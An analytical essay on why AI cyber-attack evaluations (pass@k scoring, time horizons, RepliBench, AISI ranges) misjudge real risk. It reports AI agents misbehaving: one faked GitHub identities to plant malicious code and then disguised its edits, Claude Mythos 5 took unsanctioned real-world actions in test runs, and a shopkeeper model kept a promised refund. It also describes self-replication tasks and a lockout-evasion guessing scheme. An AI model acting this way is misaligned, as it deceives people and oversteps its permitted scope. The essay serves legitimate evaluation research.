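Losing a server or an internet address need not set an attacker back much either. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in nine other countries, describes how hackers linked to China route attacks through hijacked home routers and cameras. One such network infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. The operators keep adding devices as others drop out, and several groups may share a network, so blocking a single address achieves little.

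In 2024, a broker cited by Pesoli and colleagues offered up to $3 million for a zero-day exploit against the Chrome browser and $5 million to $7 million for one against iPhones. These prices are for exclusive, reliable exploits that are hard to detect, and most criminals buy something simpler. An older study, Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*, found that buyers on criminal forums typically offered $2,000 for exploits of publicly known flaws and over $10,000 for zero-days. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) gives a range of $500 to $300,000 for zero-days, though some of its price data dates from 2012.

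An exploit's market price can be a poor guide to what losing it costs the owner. A manager at a US defence contractor stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million, or at most $500,000 each on average. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* gives a rare official figure for the contractor's loss, $35 million.

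However, an attacker doesn't lose a zero-day every time an attack fails. CFR's *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* cites RAND research that puts the average life of a zero-day exploit at seven years. About a quarter last no more than 18 months, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. If a $3 million exploit had a 1% chance of exposure with each failure, that risk would add $30,000 to B. This is still far more than any of the attempts described above cost to run.

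AI may make exploits cheaper to replace. In an Anthropic experiment, several hundred attempts costing about $4,000 in total produced two crude browser exploits, or roughly $2,000 each. Pesoli and colleagues point out that the test environment had some security features removed and that Firefox's other defences would have stopped both exploits. The $2,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to the price of an exploit that works on a real target, although newer models have probably lowered that price.

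Human labour can cost more than computing, even when the target resets. In another Anthropic project, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports of possible flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla accepted 22 as genuine. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that checking the reports would add $255 to $2,545 to the cost of finding each genuine flaw, if an expert spent half an hour to two hours on each report at $100 to $250 an hour. Attackers avoid much of this cost if they can test suspected flaws automatically.

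### RepliBench and its simulated services

AISI's *RepliBench* measures skills that an AI model would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. It is the best-known test of whether an agent can acquire accounts, money and computing power. Its tasks include signing up for an Amazon cloud account, sending a bitcoin payment and passing an identity check with a fabricated ID card and a matching selfie.

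AISI simulated outside services wherever it could, including payment processors and cloud providers. In the Amazon task, it also simulated the emails, the text messages and the people whom agents tried to persuade to give them money. The identity check was a simple stand-in for those that banks use. AISI describes no penalty for a rejected application, such as a blocked phone number or a fraud flag that would carry over to the agent's next attempt.

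The scoring is also lenient. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups. A 50% pass@10 on a single task can mean a success rate of 6.7% per attempt, or about 14 rejections for every success. Fourteen phone verifications at the US price would add less than $4. But a cloud provider that saw 14 similar applications might start rejecting all of them, which would also lower the agent's success rate.

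Every model failed the identity check in the original results. AISI expected this to change as image generation improved. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* says AISI has since seen models become more successful at passing such checks. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that, in results from the third quarter of 2025, models were best at obtaining money and computing power and weaker at copying themselves and keeping their access. AISI notes that the improvements came in controlled, simplified environments.

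Newer tests haven't filled the gap. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents took over computing power instead of buying it, and most runs used fresh simulated machines, so agents lost no accounts or money when they failed. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compares security agents at fixed levels of spending, but it counts what the agents use while working, such as tool calls and database queries, not what a failure would destroy.

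The closest thing to a test with real accounts happened by accident, when AISI's agents acted on the live internet in July 2026. One agent created false identities on the software-sharing site GitHub to get malicious code into a public project. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. GitHub later suspended the account, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The agent evidently saw identities as replaceable, but a maintainer who had caught one false contributor would probably have been more suspicious of the next.

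Evaluators could add such losses to a simulated service fairly easily. They could give an agent five phone numbers and two identities for the whole series of attempts, and permanently cancel any it used in a rejected application. The score would then measure how many successes the agent could get from those assets. The attempts would no longer be independent, so evaluators would have to repeat the whole series to estimate a success rate.

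### When the losses are too small to matter

Criminals can replace most of these assets cheaply, and states can afford almost any of them, so B matters little for many attacks. Losses from failed attempts exceed the running costs only when B is greater than c/(1 − p). With AISI's average of $10 per attempt and a 30% success rate, the threshold is about $14. Losing a $0.26 phone verification with each failure would raise the cost of a success from $33.33 to $33.94.

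The same goes for a criminal who uses a $2,000 exploit for a known flaw against hundreds of companies that haven't updated their software. Irregular recommends its measure for attackers like these, who have many possible targets and face few consequences for failing.

The losses matter when a replacement is expensive, slow to obtain or worse than the original. A new account is a poor substitute for one that has built a good reputation over a year. Losing a zero-day also matters to a small criminal group that spent $10,000 on it and has no other.

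Money rarely holds states back, but Irregular notes that when a state attacks a specific, sensitive system, a failure can cause a political crisis or permanently close that way in. How much a government minds losing an exploit also depends on how it operates. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) finds that US agencies put great weight on accuracy and stealth, so they buy very expensive zero-days. China gets more use out of each exploit, partly by continuing to attack unpatched systems after the flaw becomes public, so an exposed exploit loses less of its value to China.

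Attackers can also avoid a high cost of failure (B) by choosing a different method. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20% of breaches began with exploited software flaws, 22% with stolen credentials and 16% with phishing. If a failed exploit would cost an attacker $50,000 and a stolen password costs a few dollars, the attacker will probably try the password first. So a high cost of failure for one kind of attack is reassuring only if the cheaper alternatives are also likely to fail.

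## Weeks of activity compressed into one session

A human expert phishing for a password might spend half an hour writing an email and then wait three days for someone to fall for it. An AI agent could write the email in a minute, but it would have the same wait, so the attack would still take about three days of calendar time.

Sandboxed tests mostly compress calendar time. The 20 hours of expert work in The Last Ones could easily take several weeks on a real network, but on the range an agent does it all in one session.

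### What a time horizon measures

People often misread METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR finds it by fitting a curve of the model's success rate against the time tasks take humans.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent spends on it, so a model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A METR note describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" means the work can't be split up and done in parallel, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

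Sandboxed tests span little calendar time. METR says a full evaluation of about 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, so no task can include a week of waiting.

Time horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

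The long horizons are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its task set at the time couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. That set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates too.

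*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then really be 17 hours or 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

Extrapolating from short tasks is also risky. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks become barely more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

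Everyday work also differs from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and come with clear instructions. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons on real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and the METR-style estimates were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Naam extrapolated those estimates from a separate index of AI capability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but a gap of that size would be hard to explain by measurement error alone.

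### What happens during the missing weeks

Attackers often have to wait, for example until an employee opens an attachment or an administrator logs in to a machine where the attackers can steal the password. A test without simulated employees has to leave such steps out or make them instant. This makes the agent's job easier, because it doesn't have to keep track of an unfinished plan for days. It also removes opportunities, since no administrator will log in and leave a password to steal.

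An attacker can get past some defences by waiting. Many real login pages clear the count of wrong guesses after a while. If the login page in the earlier example did so after 30 minutes, an attacker could make four guesses every half hour, staying under the limit of five, and try all 100 candidate passwords in 12 hours. An agent in a two-hour test would have time to try only 16.

A real target also changes over several weeks. Administrators may install an update that removes the flaw an attacker was relying on, but they may also add a badly configured server, or somebody may publish a new flaw that the company is slow to fix. An agent tested on a network that never changes encounters neither these setbacks nor these new openings.

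An intruder who needs weeks to finish an attack has to keep access while machines restart, stolen sessions expire and employees change their passwords. Few ranges test this, although some machines in AGENTCYBERRANGE restart periodically. Losing access lowers the success rate of real attacks, but long access can also raise it, because an intruder who has read a company's email for a month will know who approves payments.

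Some errors take days to surface. An agent might install a back door that stops working when the servers restart at the weekend, or break a backup job that somebody checks on Mondays. If the test ends on Friday, the attempt counts as a success. A phishing email can also count as a failure because the test ended before the next morning, when someone would have answered it.

Models may handle slow feedback worse than fast feedback because of how developers train them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm.

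### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how success falls with length in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every unit of work, and one failure ruins the task. If h is the length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

0.5^(t/h)

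This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Both t and h are in human working time. For an agent with a horizon of 40 hours, about one working week, the model gives:

| Length of task, in human working time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 35 minutes | 99% |
| 4 hours | 93% |
| 13 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 80 hours | 25% |
| 160 hours | 6% |

So an agent that succeeds on half of week-long tasks would succeed on only one in 16 four-week tasks. To succeed on half of the four-week tasks, its time horizon would have to quadruple, which would take about seven months at the current doubling time.

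Ord found that the model fitted METR's data reasonably well, but it's hard to get a useful prediction from it for a particular attack. For Claude Opus 4.6, with a 12-hour horizon, it predicts a 31% chance of completing a 20-hour attack like The Last Ones. The ends of the horizon's confidence interval give 7% and 81%. In AISI's April results, Opus 4.6 had never completed The Last Ones.

One objection is that the formula describes an average over many tasks, not the odds on any one of them. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on fewer than 2% of them.

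Much of the apparent steady risk of slipping up therefore comes from the agent lacking a skill that the task requires. Longer tasks require more skills, so they are more likely to require one the agent lacks. Even with unlimited retries, an attacker using GPT-5 could complete only about two-thirds of tasks of this length.

Another objection is that agents can recover from mistakes. A wrong command does no lasting harm if the agent notices the error message and tries something else, so the model should include only mistakes that the agent never corrects. The chance of making such a mistake needn't be constant. It could rise as the agent's notes fill up with wrong assumptions, or fall once the agent understands the network. Ord noted that the success rate of the people METR timed fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts, possibly because people are better at correcting earlier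 mistakes.

The top of the table is also untested. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. No one has such a set, so the 35-minute figure comes entirely from the formula.

### Reliability on longer tasks

Some direct evidence on length comes from Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*. They wrote 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, sorted them by how long a person would need, and gave ten open models three attempts at each. These are the pass@1 results for all ten models together and for two of them:

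| Human time | Average of ten models | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 75.8% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 47.5% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 84.8% | 22.2% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 79.8% | 34.3% |

Models' performance on short tasks was a poor predictor of their performance on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B did about equally well on the shortest tasks, but on the longest, Llama succeeded 54.5% of the time and Qwen succeeded 34.3% of the time.

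The effect of length depended heavily on the type of work. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, the average programming score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the document processing score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need just 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while a programming task of the same length may need 15 to 25. A person has to read all the pages, which an agent does almost instantly. Human time can therefore mislead as a measure of difficulty for an agent, and an intrusion that consists largely of reading stolen files may be much easier for an agent than human time would indicate.

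Khanal and colleagues' figures don't really support their conclusion that reliability falls faster than a constant chance of failure would predict. They assume that tasks in the third row are about four times as long as those in the first, which gives a prediction of 33% for Qwen3 30B, well above the actual 22%. But by their own categories the ratio is at least six, and a ratio of six gives 19%. The three strongest models did better than predicted even with a ratio of four. On average, the models did no worse on the longest tasks than on those in the row above.

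Khanal and colleagues do have some evidence that agents fail to recover. The share of attempts in which the model GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. They take this as a sign that agents tend to stick with early mistakes. But each task had three to six parts whatever its length, so the first part of a long task was also more work.

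The set-up also made recovery harder. The software stopped any agent that repeated the same action three times within six steps, and it limited each attempt to 120,000 tokens of input, far less than the 100 million that AISI allows on its ranges. Some of the decline with length may reflect agents reaching the token limit.

An agent that works for weeks has to rely on notes, since it can't keep everything it has seen in its context window. When Khanal and colleagues gave the models a notepad, no model's long-task score improved, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Writing and rereading the notes used up steps and context. The result may not hold for stronger models with far more of both.

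Some researchers advise splitting a long task into short pieces and restarting the agent at each boundary. They calculate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% to 92.9%, but 92.9% is its chance of completing one short task. If four such pieces all have to succeed, the chance is 74%, which is lower than the 79.8% without splitting. Splitting helps when the agent can check each piece and redo it. With one retry per piece, the chance of completing all four rises to 98%. An attacker can usually check and retry on a private copy of a program, but often can't on a live network.

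### A simulated shop and a real one

Cybersecurity has no good comparison between a compressed operation and the same operation at its natural pace. The nearest thing is *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, had models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, paid $2 a day in fees, ordered stock by email and set prices. When an agent had nothing left to do, it used a command to skip to the next day. Deliveries still took several simulated days, so the agent had to plan ahead, but it did so without waiting in real time.

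In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for Project Vend. Claude chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people restocked the shelves.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the best performer) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Duration | Several simulated months | About one real month |
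| Number of runs | 5 | 1 |
| Starting value | $500 | About $1,000 |
| Final value | $2,218 on average, $476 in the worst run | Under $800 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet easily beat the one person who tried the simulation, who ended with $844, but it was erratic. In one run it acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to restock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between such breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up.

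The real shop lost money in more ordinary ways. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let employees talk it into discounts and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and around 1 April it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer.

Both versions went better with later models. On Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year and again starts with $500, Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,000 in February 2026. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that the real shop had largely stopped losing money on a weekly basis after the company moved it to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5 and introduced better tools and stricter procedures. But when the Wall Street Journal hosted a similar machine in its newsroom, journalists persuaded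 the model running it to give away stock, including a PlayStation, and the machine lost hundreds of dollars.

The gap between $2,218 and under $800 doesn't measure the effect of compressing time, because the models, tools, products and customers all differed and there was only one real run. Many of the real customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing the shopkeeper. Most of the real losses came from dealing with people, and an afternoon with equally pushy simulated customers might have revealed the same weaknesses.

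Delayed consequences mattered in one case. Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a simulated customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. A real customer would probably have complained, and the shop would have had to deal with the complaint a week later.

### How fast real intrusions move

Compressing weeks of activity into one session distorts a test less if real attacks are also fast, and many are. The security firm CrowdStrike measures how long intruders take to get from the first machine they control to another. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, down from 48 minutes a year earlier. The fastest took 27 seconds.

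Intruders often stay much longer than that. According to *M-Trends 2025*, from Google's security firm Mandiant, intruders in 2024 went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. The median was 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, as ransomware gangs do when they demand payment, and 26 days when an outside organisation alerted the victim.

These figures don't show how long an attack needs to take. An intruder may copy everything it wants on the first day and stay another month in case something better turns up. Both firms also see only the intrusions that someone eventually detected, so the most patient and careful attackers are probably missing from the data.

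An agent that works faster than a person avoids some of the risks that a sandbox leaves out. Suppose an attack would take a person 40 hours, an agent has a 50% chance of doing that work correctly, and each calendar day brings a 3% chance that an update or a changed password shuts the intruder out for good. If the attack is spread over 20 days, it succeeds 27% of the time. If the agent finishes within one day, the attack succeeds 48.5% of the time, close to the 50% that a test on an unchanging network would give.

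GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy suggest that such speeds are realistic, at least where nothing forces the agent to wait. A one-session test therefore has a fairly realistic timescale for an attack by a ransomware gang that wants to encrypt a company's files and leave.

However, an agent that does 20 days of activity in one day also triggers 20 days of alerts that day, and a burst of thousands is easier to notice than a few each hour. An attacker worried about detection may slow the agent down and accept the risk that the network changes in the meantime.

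Some attacks need calendar time, however capable the agent. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for six months can't finish in a day. Evaluators could test such attacks without spending six months by simulating days, as Vending-Bench does. Whenever the agent chose to wait, the range would jump to the next morning, restart some machines, change some passwords, install any updates that were due and let simulated employees answer their email.

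## How risk assessments report repeated attempts

AI developers publish test results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Government institutes publish similar reports on the models they test. To apply a score from either to a real attack, a reader needs to know how many attempts the model had and whether one success counted as a pass.

### Ten, sixteen or thirty attempts

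Wei and colleagues compared the main reports from around the start of 2025. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each hacking task with its o3 and o4-mini models and reported pass@12. Anthropic used 30 attempts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The British and American AI safety institutes used 10 in their joint test of OpenAI's o1 and varied the number of actions per attempt from 1 to 100.

Scores based on such different numbers of attempts aren't comparable. If an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its pass@10 is 40%, its pass@12 is 46% and its pass@30 is 79%.

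Pass@12 from 16 attempts is also close to a yes-or-no measure. One success in 16 gives a score of 75%, two give 95%, and five or more give 100%, so an agent that succeeds in a third of its attempts gets the same score as one that always succeeds. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 used a simple yes-or-no measure, counting a challenge as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity.

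This method made sense for weak models, when developers mainly wanted to know whether a model could do a task at all. But none of the reports that Wei and colleagues compared included tests where the agent could carry notes between attempts, or where an attacker could retrain the model or improve the software around it. The scores therefore represent an attacker who can retry without penalty but never learns anything, unlike most real attackers.

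### What the 2026 reports count

Pass@k is less useful for stronger models. Claude Mythos Preview had a pass@1 of 100% on Cybench, so a pass@30 would have added nothing. Several newer reports give averages or plain counts instead:

| Test | Attempts per model | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert flag tasks | 5 at each task | Average success rate |
| ExploitBench | 3 in each environment | Best level reached in the three, and the average over all |
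| AISI's Zero Energy | 12 | Successes among completed runs |

The AI Security Institute used to average 10 runs of up to 2.5 million tokens on its easier flag tasks. For GPT-5 and later models it averages 5 runs, and on its harder tasks each run can use up to 50 million tokens, so the total can be ten times as large. The change favours tasks that need long attempts, but it makes rare successes easier to miss. An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt will fail all five runs 59% of the time, compared with 35% for ten runs.

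ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Anthropic published results for 41 test environments, giving both the highest level reached in three trials and the average number of capabilities, out of 16, shown across all trials. Publishing both is useful because the best result is relevant to an attacker who can retry on a private copy of the browser, while the average gives some idea of how often a single try would get that far.

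Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists four tests of cyber capability: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. All four concern software flaws, where retrying without consequences is usually realistic, but the results don't show how the model would perform on a live network.

The same is true of the main published results for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced in November as a model for finding and validating exploitable flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them (55%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 with the same software. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw.

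Very different models could produce a count like 948 of 1,724. One might exploit 55% of the flaws on the first try, while another might have a 7.7% chance per attempt on each flaw and get ten attempts at each. For someone attacking a downloaded copy of Linux, the second model would mostly just cost more to use. But if the attacker has to exploit a live server without crashing it, the first model is about seven times as likely to succeed.

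EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that in Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. AISI left the interrupted run out of the success rate. That is reasonable when the fault has nothing to do with the agent, but evaluators should limit the exclusion to such faults, because a network crash caused by the agent's own actions is a failure, and possibly a terminal one.

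Evaluators also commonly switch off the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard practice, and the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. Missing safeguards are easy to confuse with a missing security team, because safeguards and security teams both make a real attack less likely than the score implies. Safeguards limit who can use the capability, but an attacker who gets around them still has to deal with the security team, and the capability may not be enough for that.

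The distinction matters for products such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A test of Mythos 5.2 therefore shows roughly what a Fable 5.2 user could do if the safeguards failed.

### One success or reliable success

The Frontier Model Forum has put the cyber thresholds in its members' safety frameworks side by side, and their wording implies different measures:

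- One of Meta's thresholds requires "reliable exploitation" of critical zero-days before defenders can find and patch them. A single success in 30 attempts would not show that.
- Anthropic's includes "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions", which nobody can test properly on a range without monitoring.
- A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by developing working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help. The definition doesn't mention how many attempts each exploit may take.

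The choice can decide the outcome. Suppose a developer runs ten attempts at one decisive task. The table shows how often a model would cross the threshold under two possible rules:

| True success rate per attempt | At least 1 success in 10 | At least 8 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 97% | 0.2% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 17% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 93% |

A model that succeeds 30% of the time would almost always meet a threshold of at least one success in ten attempts, and almost never meet a threshold of at least eight. The lower threshold is right if the concern is an attacker with a private copy of the target, while the higher one is closer to what an attacker with one chance would want.

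However, a developer can avoid triggering a rule that counts any success by testing less. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, the chance of crossing the threshold is 14% with three attempts and 79% with thirty. A framework that uses such a rule should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance. If the rule is based on the success rate instead, extra attempts only make the estimate more precise.

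Developers rarely rely on a single number. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and initially released it only to selected customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that inform the Critical cyber assessment from other tests included for information, so readers can at least see which results influenced the decision.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, complains that Anthropic's decisions on biology are harder to follow. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biology threshold but wanted to know what score would have crossed it. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on a bacteriophage task said they couldn't have finished it within 16 hours without the model. Graders have never given a team's plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

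A well-funded weapons programme could set many teams to work and use only the best plan, so the highest score is more relevant than the average. If someone can recognise the best plan, the best from a hundred teams will usually be better than the best from a few. A threshold based on the highest score should therefore specify the number of teams, just as pass@k has to specify k.

A developer can also discount a high score because the test was unrealistic. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards was tested on running influence campaigns, and it scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. That is a fair description of the evidence, but cyber ranges also have simulated targets, and a developer that discounts high scores for lack of realism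 should say beforehand what further test would show whether the model has the capability.

After Zero Energy, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, without waiting for a more realistic test, Constantin reports. The advice is sound even if the score overstates what the model could do against an alert company, because better passwords and faster updates are useful anyway. Restricting a model's release has greater drawbacks, so it makes sense to require better evidence before doing it.

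### What the guidance asks for

The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing threshold decisions on several evaluations and other sources of evidence, since no single test is likely to be conclusive. It also acknowledges that ranges without defenders may not reflect real conditions. It does not specify how much evidence is enough or how test performance translates into risk.

The forum leaves open how to weigh help that makes a whole population of novices slightly more dangerous against help that lets a single actor carry out a large attack. This question is similar to the difference between many weak targets and one strong one. An average success rate over many companies is useful for judging the risk from the novices but not from the single actor.

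The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks them to:

- get as much out of a model in testing as the relevant malicious users could
- give evaluators enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats
- document how the test environment differs from real conditions

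The EU code doesn't prescribe a number of attempts or a choice between pass@1 and pass@k. Its first request can sensibly be read as asking developers to match the number of attempts to the attacker, from one for a spy to hundreds for criminals with a private copy of a program. But because the code leaves the measure open, two developers could both comply and still publish scores that aren't comparable.

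### Additional data that evaluators could publish

The easiest improvement would be to publish the number of attempts and successes for every task. Readers could then calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of attempts. Cybench's 40 tasks would need only a 40-row table and no further testing. The table would show how consistently a model solves each task, but the figures would still apply only to targets that reset.

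Evaluators could also measure how often an agent succeeds on its first real attempt after rehearsing. They would let the agent practise on a replica and keep its notes, then give it one attempt at a network with different passwords, software versions and machine names. Without such changes, the agent could repeat what worked in rehearsal.

This would resemble a prepared attack on one company much more closely than pass@1 or pass@10 does, but each series yields only one result. Twelve results with ten rehearsals each would take 132 runs and cost about $11,000, at the $85 AISI paid for a full run with Claude Opus 4.6. Results would also depend on how closely the replica matched the target, so evaluators would have to decide how much the attacker knows.

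A timed log of detectable actions would be more useful than a total number of alerts. If evaluators publish when each serious alert occurred and when the attack finished, readers can work out how fast a security team would have had to react. The log can't show how the agent would have behaved if it had tried to avoid detection.

Evaluators could record whether an attacker could have recovered from each failed attempt. Mythos Preview, for example, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones in April. If two of the seven failures would have ended a real operation, an attacker who kept retrying would have had a 60% chance of eventual success. If five would have ended it, the chance would have been 38%. With unlimited attempts, the usual pass@k calculation gives 100%. Whether a failure would end the operation depends on the target, so reviewers would need to agree on a description of the target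 before reading the logs.

Automated review of logs is practical on a large scale, but evaluators have to check that it covers every run. After discovering that some of its models had reached real systems during tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the software had flagged. Anthropic explains that an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of tests that turned out to have internet access.

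The incident in AISI's own testing shows why an agent's actions during a run matter as well as the result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. A table of captured flags would not have shown this. At that rate, ten independent runs would have a 90% chance of including at least one such action, so an agent that looks acceptable in a single run may be a serious liability over many.

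### How DARPA charged for wrong answers

Another approach is to make errors lower the score. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that found and repaired flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final, a proven flaw earned up to 2 points and a working repair up to 6, and the value of each fell gradually to half by the deadline. The rules then multiplied points by an accuracy factor:

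1 − (1 − r)^4

Here r is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. The factor works out as follows:

| Accurate submissions | Share of points kept |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 10% | 34% |

This is the formula for pass@4, with r in place of the success rate. The share of points a system keeps equals its chance of getting at least one of four independent submissions right.

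The penalty for inaccurate repairs discourages mass guessing, but it is mild enough to allow a fair amount of error. Ignoring the deduction for time, a system with ten accurate repairs and ten inaccurate ones has 56.25 points. Another accurate repair would add 6.4 points and another inaccurate one would subtract 0.8, so submitting a repair raises the expected score if it has more than about an 11% chance of being right.

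DARPA's rule suits a tool for software maintainers, who lose some time on a bad repair but can reject it and wait for a better one. It would be much too lenient for scoring an attack on a guarded company. An agent that is right 30% of the time keeps 76% of its points under the rule, but has a 46% chance of ever succeeding in the earlier example where half of all failures are terminal.

The time deduction would also need rethinking. Defenders benefit from fast repairs because every day of delay leaves users exposed. But an attacker may do better by working slowly to avoid setting off alarms, so a test that rewards speed could push agents towards behaviour that a security team would notice.

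### Objections to penalties

The main problem with penalties is that somebody has to choose their size. DARPA's rule uses an exponent of 4, but nothing about real attacks makes 4 a better choice than 5. Suppose one system makes 40 accurate submissions with an accuracy of 30%, and another makes 32 with an accuracy of 95%. If each accurate submission is worth one point, DARPA's rule gives them 30.4 and 32 points. Raising the exponent to 5 gives them 33.3 and 32, which reverses the ranking.

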